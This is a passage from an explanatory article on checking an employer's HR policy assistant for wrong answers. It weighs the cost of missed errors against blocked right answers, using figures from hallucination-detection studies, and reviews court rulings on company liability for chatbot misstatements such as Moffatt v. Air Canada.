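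Better assistants may also be harder to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as writers with 15 as checkers. Weak writers made mistakes that checkers could easily reject, such as contradicting themselves. Strong writers carried an early mistake through a coherent argument, and checkers accepted more of these wrong answers. A miss rate measured on an older assistant's errors could therefore understate how many of its replacement's errors get through.

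A checker from a different developer should reduce the shared misreadings, but it won't change s. To estimate s, an employer needs someone to compare a sample of approved answers with the rule that applies to each employee. A reviewer who reads only the passages the assistant retrieved will approve "12 weeks" too.

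## What does it cost to block a right answer?

When a checker blocks a right answer, the employee has to wait for the HR department, search the handbook or go without an answer. An employer can make the checker stricter so that it lets fewer wrong answers through, but it will then block more right ones. How strict it should be depends on how much harm letting a wrong answer through does compared with blocking a right one.

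### When to flag an answer

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, M the cost of a miss and B the cost of a false block. Showing the answer has an expected cost of pM, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Withholding is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

p > B / (B + M).

If blocking a right answer costs $12 and letting a wrong one through costs $600, the employer should flag any answer with more than about a 2 percent (12/612) chance of being wrong. If the two errors cost the same, it should flag only answers that are more likely wrong than right.

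This rule assumes that blocking a wrong answer has no downside. If every flagged question goes to HR, each one takes staff time whether the model's answer was right or wrong, and the threshold becomes B/M. The two thresholds are almost equal when a miss does far more harm than a false block.

The harm from a missed error also varies by subject. A wrong answer about the dress code may cause some embarrassment, while one about parental leave can cost an employee weeks of pay. An employer could therefore use a lower threshold for leave and pay than for the dress code. It would also have to calibrate the checker's probabilities on its own questions, because otherwise a stated probability of 2 percent might really be 10 percent.

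### What an HR query costs

ScottMadden's *2023 HRSS Benchmark Highlights* (2024), a survey of HR service centres, gives a rough basis for estimating B. It reports that one first-line employee handles about 6,667 calls and inquiries a year, or 26 a day. If that employee costs $80,000 a year (an assumption, not a survey figure), each inquiry costs $12. The same employee also seems to process about 4,000 transactions a year, so the cost per inquiry could be nearer $7.50. Neither figure includes the time the person asking spends waiting.

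The cost of a miss is harder to estimate. Suppose the assistant tells the employee with 8 months' service that they get 16 weeks' parental leave instead of 6. If they earn $1,000 a week and take the extra 10 weeks, someone loses $10,000. Most such errors would be caught when the employee applied for leave. If one in 20 led to the full loss and the rest did no harm, the average miss would cost $500.

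### 10,000 questions

Suppose employees ask 10,000 questions and the assistant gets 5 percent wrong, giving 500 wrong answers and 9,500 right ones. The table applies three checkers' rates from An and colleagues' government-rules test to these answers.

| Checker | Wrong answers passed | Right answers blocked | Share of flags on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | – |
| SelfCheckGPT | 106 | about 1,300 | 77% |
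| LLM judge with extended thinking | 44 | 4,275 | 90% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 9 | 8,080 | 94% |

SelfCheckGPT stops 394 wrong answers and blocks about 1,300 right ones, or 3.3 false blocks for each error stopped. The LLM judge stops only 62 more errors and blocks almost 3,000 more right answers. Switching from SelfCheckGPT to the judge is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least about 48 times as much harm as blocking a right answer. For switching from the judge to the logic checker, that ratio rises to about 109.

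If a false block costs $12, SelfCheckGPT is worth using when the average miss costs more than about $40. The judge becomes the better choice at about $580, and the logic checker at about $1,300. At the $500 estimate for parental leave, SelfCheckGPT would be the best of the three, though the judge would be close.

In general, replacing one checker with a stricter one pays if

M/B > ((1 − b)/b) × (f₂ − f₁)/(c₂ − c₁),

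where b is the base rate, f₁ and f₂ are the two false-block rates, and c₁ and c₂ are the two catch rates.

An and colleagues argue that a blocked answer in their system is a deferral rather than a failure, because the assistant can revise it or pass the question to a person. Revision considerably raised approvals on their vetted policies. But if HR had to handle every flag, the logic checker would send it 8,571 of the 10,000 questions. At 26 questions a day, one employee would need 330 working days to handle them, compared with 385 for all 10,000 if the company had no assistant. SelfCheckGPT's flags would take 65 days.

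### Rarer errors and borrowed rates

If the assistant were wrong only 1 percent of the time, strict checking would be much harder to justify, because there would be fewer errors to catch and slightly more right answers to block by mistake.

| Change | Break-even ratio M/B, 5% wrong | Break-even ratio M/B, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No checker to SelfCheckGPT | 3.3 | 17 |
| SelfCheckGPT to LLM judge | 48 | 251 |
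| LLM judge to Automated Reasoning checks | 109 | 567 |

At $12 per false block, the judge would then be worth using only if a miss cost at least about $3,000, and the logic checker only if a miss cost at least about $6,800. An employer that improves its assistant should therefore also reconsider its checker's threshold.

The catch rates and false-block rates behind all these figures come from a test on UK government web pages, and an employer should not expect the same rates on its own handbook. Even on nearly the same test, the rates can change a lot. In the 2025 version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, which used older models, SelfCheckGPT passed 15.0 percent of wrong answers and blocked 28.7 percent of right ones. The judge with extended thinking passed 15.4 percent and blocked 42.9 percent. At those rates, the judge is worse on both measures,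 so SelfCheckGPT would be the better choice however harmful a missed error is.

### When unsupported answers are mostly right

Chauhan (2026), in *PageRecall*, describes a system that answers questions about machine-learning papers and cites the pages where it found the answers. As a last step, a language model judges whether the text of the cited pages supports each answer. On 41 multiple-choice questions, this grounding gate gave the following verdicts:

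| Gate's verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 22 | 3 |
| Unsupported | 15 | 1 |

Without the gate's intervention, the system got 37 of 41 answers right, an accuracy of 0.902. Withholding every unsupported answer would have cut that to 22 of 41, or 0.537, because the scoring counts a blank as wrong. The gate would have blocked 15 right answers and one of the four wrong ones. Chauhan therefore uses it only to report which answers lack support.

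Chauhan suspected the model might know some of the papers from its training and so could answer correctly without support from the page. A policy assistant's unsupported answers should be wrong more often, since its model can't rely on public facts. On 26 questions that called for a written answer, 8 of the 14 supported answers were right, as were 5 of the 12 unsupported ones, but that difference could easily be chance.

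The gate was also limited to the extracted text, while the system that wrote the answers read tables and figures from images of the pages. A checker could likewise block right answers about benefits if text extraction had scrambled the handbook's tables. Giving the checker a readable version of the tables would reduce those false blocks without letting more errors through.

### Four responses to a flag

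The cost of a false block depends on what the employee sees after a flag.

| Response | Cost when the answer was right | How an error can still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the answer | A correct statement may disappear or change | The new version may also be wrong |
| Show the policy passage instead | The employee has to read and apply the rule | The passage may be outdated or incomplete |
| Add a warning | The employee may doubt a correct answer | The employee may rely on the answer anyway |
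| Refer the question to HR | Staff time and a delay | The HR employee may repeat the error |

NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* demonstrates referral with an online shop's assistant. If an answer scores below 0.7, the system apologises and offers to connect the customer with a person. In one example, the assistant says that customers can't return nose rings. The answer scores 0.58 because the policy rules out returning earrings but doesn't mention nose rings, so it makes sense to refer the question.

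The system also blocks a harmless reply. A customer asks for a phone number, the assistant says it can't provide one, and the reply scores 0.45 because the policy contains no contact details. An answer about refunds passes with 0.92 although it leaves out the policy's 30-day limit on returns. Lowering the threshold enough to pass the harmless reply would also let through the answer about nose rings.

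A warning is much cheaper than a referral, but it prevents less harm. If employees act on a share r of wrong answers despite the warning, the threshold becomes

B / (B + (1 − r)M).

Suppose a warning costs 50 cents of an employee's time, half of employees ignore warnings, and a missed error costs $600. The employer should warn about any answer with more than a 0.17 percent chance of being wrong, which could be nearly all of them. But employees would soon learn that most warnings are mistaken, and more would ignore them. Even at SelfCheckGPT's rates, more than three quarters of warnings would be on right answers.

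Showing the passage is a good compromise for simple rules. An employee who sees "6 weeks' paid parental leave for employees with less than 12 months' service" can apply it in seconds. It works less well for rules spread over several sections, and it would mislead anyone shown a passage from the old handbook.

An employer can also start by recording flags without acting on them. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which describes the system that includes HaluGate, recommends this setting for monitoring and for choosing a threshold. Before turning on blocking, the employer can then find out how many right answers the checker would block.

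### Repairing flagged answers

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three kinds of repair on 916 answers and summaries from RAGTruth that a detector had flagged. They split each text into claims and had a language model estimate the probability that the source supported each one. The system repaired claims below 0.5 by deleting them, replacing them with text from the source or having a model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system tried a simpler repair or deleted the claim.

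| Repair | Claims kept | Texts still judged to contain unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Deletion | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 70.5% |

The last column comes from a Llama model acting as judge. Two other judges ranked the repairs in the same order but gave widely different estimates of the improvement. All three flagged unsupported content far too often. The Llama judge reported it in 78 percent of the texts that human annotators had marked as clean, so the true error rates after repair are probably lower than those in the table.

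Repair can also damage good answers. Annotators judged 176 of the 916 flagged texts to be clean, and the system edited 83.5 percent of these. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each text it edited. Some of those claims may have been errors the annotators missed, but the model that selected claims for repair was often wrong. Only 40 percent of the claims it selected overlapped with text that annotators had marked as unsupported.

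Deletion and rewriting each failed in some of the examples. One claim combined a prison term that the source supported with an arrest date that it didn't, and deletion removed both. Rewriting replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu. It did better on a set of computer instructions, where it corrected the name of a settings section and kept the rest.

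In a policy assistant, deletion works well when the flagged claim is a separate addition, such as the sick-leave claim, but it is dangerous when the claim is a condition. If the assistant writes "You get 16 weeks. This applies after 12 months' service" and the checker wrongly flags the second sentence, deleting it makes a correct answer misleading. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't ask people whether the repaired texts were still useful, so an employer would need to test that itself.

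### How people handle a model's errors

How well referral works depends on the person who answers. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 employees of a large multinational, about a quarter of whom worked in HR, to answer HR questions with help from a language model. Each person completed eight tasks on subjects such as maternity leave, vacation and health insurance, with the company's real HR document and a draft answer on screen. Four of the drafts were hallucinated.

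Participants used some part of the draft in 92 percent of tasks when it was sound and in 13 percent when it was hallucinated. They usually recognised a bad draft, but 12 of the 34 participants used at least one. The average quality score for replies, based on six yes-or-no questions, fell from 5.77 with sound drafts to 4.34 with hallucinated ones.

Some of that fall may have come from the questions, because the bad drafts answered different questions from the good ones. For example, the document didn't give the number of days of maternity leave, and the correct reply was to ask a manager. People could find such a question difficult even without a bad draft.

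The researchers tried three ways of making people think harder. Participants had to write their own answer before seeing the draft, read the document first, or work with highlights on the sentences most similar to the draft. None significantly reduced the harm from hallucinated drafts. One participant who had to write first replied that they didn't have the information, then saw the hallucinated draft and changed their answer to repeat its claim. Others added a false draft to their own correct answer, so their replies contradicted themselves.

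HR staff reviewing flagged answers could do worse than these participants. Half the drafts in the study were bad, and the instructions warned participants that the AI might be wrong. In the 10,000-question example, only 6 percent of the answers flagged by the logic checker would be wrong. A reviewer who has just approved 15 right answers in a row may not read the next one closely.

Human review also needs its own place in the decision rule. *SIFT* (2026), which tests whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, assigns separate costs to a miss, a false alarm and a review. If a review costs A and always gives the right result, referral is the cheapest choice when

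A/M < p < 1 − A/B.

Suppose a review costs $12, a miss costs $600 and blocking a right answer costs $30 because the employee is left without one. The employer should show answers with less than a 2 percent chance of being wrong, refer those between 2 and 60 percent for review, and withhold the rest. *SIFT* assumes that 40 percent of cases are bad and finds that reviewing 40 to 50 percent of all cases is best when misses are costly. It also says that the 51 percent review rate its certified setting requires would be unacceptable in most deployments.

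### Cheap checks before costly ones

An employer can save money by running a cheap check on every answer and a costly one on only some of them. For HaluGate, the expected cost per question is

C₁ + q(C₂ + kC₃).

C₁ is the cost of deciding whether a question needs a factual check, and q is the share of questions that need one. C₂ is the cost of the word-level detector, C₃ is the cost of explaining one flagged phrase, and k is the average number of flagged phrases. If half the questions need checking, the first stage roughly halves the cost of the later stages. A policy assistant would save less, since most of the questions it gets are factual.

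In *RAGScope*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that uses simple signals, such as shared words and matching numbers, and takes about 6 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor. Of RAGTruth's 900 question-answering responses, 17.8 percent were faulty. Among the tenth the gate ranked riskiest, 46.7 percent were faulty, so reviewing that tenth would be a good use of staff time, though it contains only about a quarter of all the faulty answers. In the half the gate ranked safest, 6.7 percent were still faulty, which is too many to show those answers without another check.

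Staging with stronger models has a similar weakness. Do Rosario and Atef sent only some claims from Jev to GPT-6 Astra, and the combination approved 19.2 percent of unsupported claims, compared with 14.1 percent for GPT-6 Astra alone. If 5 percent of an employer's claims were unsupported, the combination would miss about 2.5 more of them per 1,000 claims and save $6, or about $2.40 per extra miss. A mistake about parental leave could cost far more. Since overall accuracy was about the same, the combination presumably blocked fewer supported claims, and at $12 per blocked claim, that difference would matter more than the model's fees.

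A second check can instead review the flags before they reach a person. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a checker for answers based on European heart-disease guidelines. People audited 606 claims the checker had flagged and found 284 real errors and 235 mistaken flags. A second LLM judge then confirmed 234 of the real errors and 113 of the mistaken flags.

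Counting only the flags confirmed by a second verdict would remove 122 mistaken flags but let 50 real errors through. That is 2.4 false flags removed for each new miss, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss does less than 2.4 times as much harm as a false block. For questions about pay or leave, it would be better to use the second verdict to decide which flags HR staff review first. The judge cost less than a cent per claim.

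Using a stronger checker throughout costs more but can catch far more errors. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had a small model solve hard maths problems and other models check its solutions. GPT-4o mini missed 42 percent of the wrong solutions, and GPT-4.1 missed about 5 percent. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46 percent of all solutions when only 39 percent were wrong, which implies it rejected about 15 percent of the right ones.

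### Choosing a threshold from labelled answers

An employer can use the decision rule without calibrated probabilities if people have labelled a sample of its assistant's answers. The employer runs the checker on the sample at several thresholds and calculates how many more right answers each stricter setting blocks for every extra error it catches. It should keep making the checker stricter until that ratio exceeds M/B.

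Mulakkayala and colleagues' results can serve as an example. They compared their model's scores with human labels on 6,921 claims, of which 1,206 were unsupported:

| Flag claims scoring below | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Extra false flags per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 | 1,098 | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 5.4 |
| 0.90 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 10.6 |

If a miss is eight times as bad as a false flag, 0.50 is the best of these thresholds. Moving from 0.10 to 0.50 adds 5.4 false flags for each extra error caught, which is worthwhile at that ratio, but moving from 0.50 to 0.90 adds 10.6, which is not. If a miss is 20 times as bad, 0.90 is the best choice for the employer. Choosing by F1 would give 0.10, because F1 doesn't account for how much worse a miss is than a false flag.

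Another approach is to limit the share of flags that are mistaken. *HALT-RAG* (2025) picks the threshold with the highest F1 among those at which at least 70 percent of flags are correct. This keeps the review queue manageable, but it can let through too many harmful errors. A 70 percent minimum allows fewer than one false block for every two catches. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false block, an employer should accept up to 50 false blocks for one more catch.

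An employer can also start from the catch rate it needs. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) does this with split conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from the scores of labelled examples. Suppose the employer has 99 answers labelled wrong and wants to miss no more than 10 percent of new wrong answers. It ranks the 99 from least to most suspicious and blocks any new answer that scores at or above the tenth. The next wrong answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 10 percent chance of scoring below the tenth and being missed. This limit holds on average over possible samples, and only while new errors resemble the labelled ones. The method doesn't limit false blocks, so a poor checker could meet the target by flagging almost everything.

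The sample has to come from the employer's own assistant. According to *The Semantic Illusion*, a threshold of 0.5 might catch 90 percent of hallucinations in one dataset and 60 percent in another. Liu and colleagues trained a simple gate on five collections and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. Its average AUROC was 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. Training it on 50 labelled examples from the test collection raised the average to 0.665, and 200 examples raised it to 0.685.

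### How many wrong answers the sample needs

Only wrong answers reveal anything about the catch rate, so their number matters more than the size of the whole sample. If a checker catches a share c of n wrong answers, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(c(1 − c)/n).

The table assumes a catch rate of 80 percent and a random sample of the assistant's answers.

| Wrong answers in the sample | Margin of error | Answers to label if 5% are wrong | Answers to label if 1% are wrong |
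|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 250 | ±5 points | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 20,000 | 100,000 |

About 250 wrong answers are enough for a reasonably precise estimate, and 100 are enough to tell whether the checker catches most errors or only half. At three minutes per answer, labelling 5,000 answers would take one person 250 hours. Rajput and colleagues had only 70 to 170 wrong answers in each of their tests, and the 95 percent interval for GPT-4o mini's 42 percent miss rate was 32 to 53 percent.

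A perfect result on a small sample can also mislead. A checker that catches all 60 wrong answers in a sample could still miss about 5 percent of wrong answers overall, because a checker with that miss rate would catch all 60 about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰). To rule out a miss rate above 1 percent with the same confidence, the employer would need the checker to catch every wrong answer in a sample of about 300.

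The false-block rate is much easier to measure because right answers are plentiful. If the checker blocks 14 percent of 1,000 right answers, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. An employer that can't afford to find 250 wrong answers can still estimate how much work the checker will create for HR.

Labelling only the flagged answers would save time, but it would not reveal the errors the checker missed. Rajput and colleagues found that a checker's verdicts can greatly understate the error rate. They repeatedly retrained a small model on corrected versions of the answers its checker had rejected, which made the model worse. The error rate estimated from the checker's verdicts stayed near 3 percent throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14 to 32 percent. An employer should therefore keep labelling a random sample of the answers its checker approves, especially after changing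 the assistant's model or the handbook.

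## Must the employer answer for what the assistant said?

Courts and tribunals have so far mostly held companies responsible for what their chatbots tell the public. No court appears to have decided a case where an employer's HR chatbot misinformed an employee, so any answer has to draw on older cases about human advisers, staff handbooks and benefit plans. Those cases suggest that an employer can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, but that it doesn't always owe what the chatbot promised.

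### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known chatbot ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereavement travel on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel.

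Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly from Vancouver to Toronto and C$845.38 to fly back, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

The tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss caused by a careless false statement. Moffatt had to prove five things. The employee with 8 months' service, whose assistant gave the paid parental leave as 16 weeks instead of 6, would have to prove the same five things in a country with the same rule.

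| What the claimant must prove | Moffatt | Employee told "16 weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care | The airline was serving a consumer | Likely, because the employer provides the assistant for such questions |
| An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement | The airline didn't allow claims after travel | The handbook gives 6 weeks |
| Carelessness | The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | Depends on how the employer tested and monitored the assistant |
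| Reasonable reliance | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website over another | Harder to prove if the employee knew the handbook rule |
| Loss caused by that reliance | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare | None if HR corrects the answer before the employee acts on it |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It said that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

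The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. Customers don't have to check one part of a company's website against another. An employer could therefore be liable for a wrong answer even if the assistant linked to the correct page of the handbook.

Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The award seems to be C$10 too low, because the two fares add up to C$1,640.36 but the tribunal used C$1,630.36 in its calculation.

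The decision doesn't bind any court, even in British Columbia. According to Alexander Holburn's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, the tribunal handles certain claims of up to C$5,000. A single member decided this case on written submissions, and Air Canada presented little evidence. It relied on its contract terms without submitting them and gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used. A better-prepared company might have produced a contract term that limited its liability or shown how it tested the chatbot.

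The tribunal's legal test comes from *Queen v. Cognos* (1993), a Supreme Court of Canada decision about an employer, so the test has more authority than the tribunal itself. In a job interview, a Cognos manager described a major project without mentioning that the company hadn't yet approved its funding. The applicant moved his family from Calgary to Ottawa for the job and lost it when the company cut back the project. The court held Cognos liable. A Canadian employee who relied on an HR assistant could therefore cite a binding employment case as well as *Moffatt*.

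### Chatbot rulings in 2026

The most detailed ruling since then is from Germany, where the Higher Regional Court of Hamm decided a case against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, on 12 May 2026. Its chatbot had told users that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had completed specialist training. According to the company, an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own texts, which didn't contain the false claim.

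Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so its answers weren't the company's own conduct. The court disagreed, describing the chatbot as a technical tool that the company used to communicate with customers. After a complaint, Aesthetify had added an instruction to the prompt and a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist doctor. The court took this as evidence that the company could control the answers and could have prevented the error before launch.

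The company also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would check its answers. The court found no evidence of this and said many people trust a computer's answer because they expect machines to make fewer errors than humans. It did not decide whether a company is responsible for a false answer that a user provokes with a leading question. That could matter when an employee's question contains a false premise, such as "Since I get 20 weeks", and the assistant accepts it.

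A consumer association brought the case under unfair-competition law and won an injunction and €260 in costs without having to prove that a customer had lost money. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final as of June.

Two other German courts reached similar conclusions about false statements that harmed the organisations they described. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued an interim injunction against Google on 28 May over AI search summaries that linked a publisher to scams. It treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than as search results. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports a Hamburg ruling about a false claim by Grok, the chatbot on X, that an association received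 government funding.

Kifid (2026), which handles complaints about financial services in the Netherlands, rejected a customer's claim for €8,159.66 against the online bank Bunq. The customer had wanted to stop a direct debit, and the bank's chatbot suggested moving the money to a savings account. The account allowed only two withdrawals a month, and the customer couldn't fully use the money for more than two months. The claim failed because the chat log showed that the chatbot had mentioned the two remaining withdrawals immediately after its suggestion.

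By the same reasoning, an employee with 8 months' service would have a weak claim if the assistant had written "You get 16 weeks after 12 months' service", but the log would support the employee's claim if the assistant had written only "You get 16 weeks".

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision as of June. In October, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, reported none in South Africa, though they thought courts there could follow *Moffatt*. The underlying idea predates chatbots. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, cites an earlier US case in which the insurer State Farm had to honour a policy renewal its computer had issued.

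DLA Piper suggests that courts may be making companies "effectively" strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. The two rulings it discusses don't go quite that far. The Canadian tribunal required carelessness, although it readily inferred it, and the German case was about stopping a false claim rather than compensating someone for it.

A California statute enacted in 2025, AB 316, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute whether the assistant's answer caused the loss, whether the harm was foreseeable and how much others were at fault.

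### What the employee loses

None of these cases involved an employer's own assistant. The closest lawsuit appears to be Nippon Life's against OpenAI, which Mondaq's *Chatbots, counsel and caution* describes. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT gave an employee unlicensed legal advice in a benefits dispute and induced the employee to break a settlement. But ChatGPT was not the employer's HR assistant, and the plaintiff is an insurer rather than a misled employee.

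For an employee, a lot depends on whether the wrong answer understated a legal right, overstated a company benefit or led to an irreversible decision.

Suppose the law guarantees 10 weeks' paid parental leave and the assistant says 6. The employee is still entitled to 10, because neither a handbook nor a chatbot can reduce a statutory minimum. At $1,000 a week, the missing four weeks are worth $4,000. The employee doesn't need to prove that the employer was careless, but must discover the error before the deadline for a claim.

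US federal law has a similar rule for unpaid leave. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks. An employer that wrongly tells them they have none can be liable even if the mistake was honest, but the employee must show that it caused harm. Someone with 8 months' service wouldn't normally qualify, because the Act requires 12 months, although state law may be more generous.

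If the assistant promises 16 weeks of paid leave when the company gives 6, no statute entitles the employee to the other 10. The employee needs to show either that the employer made a binding promise or that it carelessly gave false information. In a promise claim, the employee seeks the extra 10 weeks' pay. In a negligence claim, the employee seeks only the loss that the false answer caused, which can be a very different sum.

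| What happened | Claim for a binding promise | Claim for negligence |
|---|---|---|
| HR corrected the answer before the leave began | 10 more weeks' paid leave, worth $10,000 | Usually nothing |
| The employee took 16 weeks but would otherwise have returned after 6 | $10,000 | Up to $10,000, less savings such as childcare |
| The employee would have taken 16 weeks anyway | $10,000 | Nothing for lost pay |

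A missed deadline can do more damage than a wrong number of weeks. If the employer set the deadline, it can often solve the problem by accepting a late application. It may not be able to waive an insurer's deadline or restore a job that the employee left because of a wrong answer.

### Benefit plans in the United States

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, governs most private employers' pension and health plans, but it often doesn't cover paid parental leave. If an employer keeps paying normal wages during the leave from its own funds, Labor Department regulations generally treat that as a payroll practice rather than a benefit plan. State law would then govern any claim over the assistant's answer of "16 weeks".

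ERISA would usually govern a question about adding the baby to the employee's health plan. US group health plans must give new parents at least 30 days to request this. If the plan allows 30 days but the assistant says 60, and the employee applies on day 45, the plan may refuse to cover the baby until the next annual enrolment period.

Under ERISA, people who have discretion over running a plan are fiduciaries and must act prudently and solely in the interest of the plan's members. Nixon Peabody's *AI in benefits administration* (2025) notes that, according to the Labor Department, technology doesn't reduce these duties. Mondaq's *Opportunities and risks of using AI in employee benefits administration* warns that relying improperly on inaccurate AI output could breach them. But a wrong answer isn't automatically a breach. Someone who explains a plan's rules without having discretion usually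 isn't a fiduciary, although the people who choose and supervise that person may be.

The Supreme Court held in *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996) that an employer can breach its fiduciary duty by misleading employees about their benefits. Varity had moved its failing businesses into a new subsidiary and persuaded employees to transfer by assuring them their benefits were secure. The subsidiary was insolvent from the start, and the employees lost benefits when it collapsed. The Court allowed them to seek reinstatement in the old plan. But Varity deliberately deceived its employees, so the case doesn't establish that an employer is liable for an assistant's unintentional error.

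*CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011) makes it harder to enforce the mistaken answer itself. CIGNA had changed its pension plan and given employees misleading descriptions of the new one. The Supreme Court held that a summary of a plan is not part of the plan's terms, even though ERISA requires employers to provide one. If an official summary can't change the terms, an assistant's answer almost certainly can't, so the deadline in the health-plan example remains 30 days.

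The court did describe other remedies that might be available. A judge might rewrite plan terms after fraud or mistake, hold an employer to what it told its employees, or order a fiduciary to pay for the loss it caused. Lower courts disagree about the last remedy, so an employee's chance of recovering money may depend on where they sue. In *Rose v. PSA Airlines* (2023), for example, a federal appeals court rejected a broad right to compensation.

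Estoppel is the legal doctrine that holds someone to an earlier statement. The employee must usually show that the employer misstated something material, and that they reasonably relied on the misstatement and ended up worse off. For ERISA plans, many courts also require an ambiguous plan term, extraordinary circumstances or both. The parent who was told "60 days" would have difficulty proving estoppel if the plan clearly stated 30, because courts often consider it unreasonable to rely on an informal statement that contradicts a clear document.

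One exception is *Bloemker v. Laborers' Local 265 Pension Fund* (2010). A pension fund had certified a retiree's monthly payment in writing, then reduced it because of a calculation error and asked him to repay the excess. A federal appeals court let his estoppel claim proceed despite the plan's clear terms, partly because he couldn't reasonably have done the calculation himself. An assistant that miscalculates a pension might give rise to a similar claim, though a simple deadline is easier for an employee to look up.

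*Kenseth v. Dean Health Plan* is closer to the case of a policy assistant. Before an operation, Deborah Kenseth phoned her health plan's customer-service line, and an employee told her the plan would cover it. The plan then refused to pay, leaving her with a bill of nearly $78,000. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected her estoppel claim but allowed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty to continue, because the plan's documents were unclear and the plan had invited members to phone with questions without warning them that they couldn't rely on the answers. In 2013, after *Amara*, the same court held that she might recover money if she proved the breach.

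The court distinguished an isolated mistake by a call-centre employee from a failure to provide clear documents and a reliable way of getting answers. In the case of the baby's health cover, this suggests an employee would do better to focus on how the employer set up and supervised the assistant than on the one wrong answer.

### When a handbook binds, and what a disclaimer does

A US employee would usually turn to state contract law to claim leave paid from the employer's own funds. In *Duldulao v. Saint Mary of Nazareth Hospital* (1987), the Illinois Supreme Court set out a common approach. A handbook creates a contract if it contains a promise clear enough for an employee to see it as an offer, the employer distributes it so that the employee learns of the promise, and the employee then starts or keeps working.

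Under that approach, "Employees with less than 12 months' service will receive 6 weeks' paid parental leave" could be binding, while "We aim to support new parents" probably couldn't. The wrong answer of "16 weeks" is harder to enforce because the assistant was describing an existing policy. The employee would have to show that it was reasonable to understand the answer as a new offer from someone with authority to change that policy.

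Many employers state in the handbook that it isn't a contract. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a handbook's promise of job security could bind the employer unless it contained a clear and prominent disclaimer. Such a disclaimer can therefore defeat a claim that the handbook itself guarantees 6 weeks. It can't remove a statutory right, and it generally doesn't allow an employer to take back wages already earned.

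An employee without a contract can sometimes rely on promissory estoppel. This applies if the employer should have expected its promise to influence the employee, the employee acted on it, and enforcing it is the only way to avoid injustice. An employee who had arranged to return after 16 weeks and given up a childcare place would have a better claim than one who had only read the answer. The court can award less than the full promise, such as the cost of finding new childcare.

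US courts have considered similar mistakes about statutory leave. In *Dobrowski v. Jay Dee Contractors* (2009), an employer told a worker he qualified for family and medical leave when he didn't, then dismissed him after he took time off for surgery. A federal appeals court accepted that an employer could sometimes lose the right to deny eligibility after making this mistake. But the worker had planned the surgery before the employer gave him the wrong information, so he couldn't show he had relied on it.

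Unlike a disclaimer in the handbook, a disclaimer on the assistant doesn't change what the employer promised, but it can make reliance on a wrong answer less reasonable. Government Technology reports that experts thought a warning to users might have spared Air Canada liability. The ruling in Hamm is less reassuring for employers. The court refused to assume that users distrust AI, though it didn't have to decide what effect an explicit warning would have.

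A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" would probably help the employer's defence less than a warning, placed next to the answer, that parental leave depends on length of service and that HR must confirm the dates. An employer would weaken its defence by telling staff to use the assistant instead of contacting HR.

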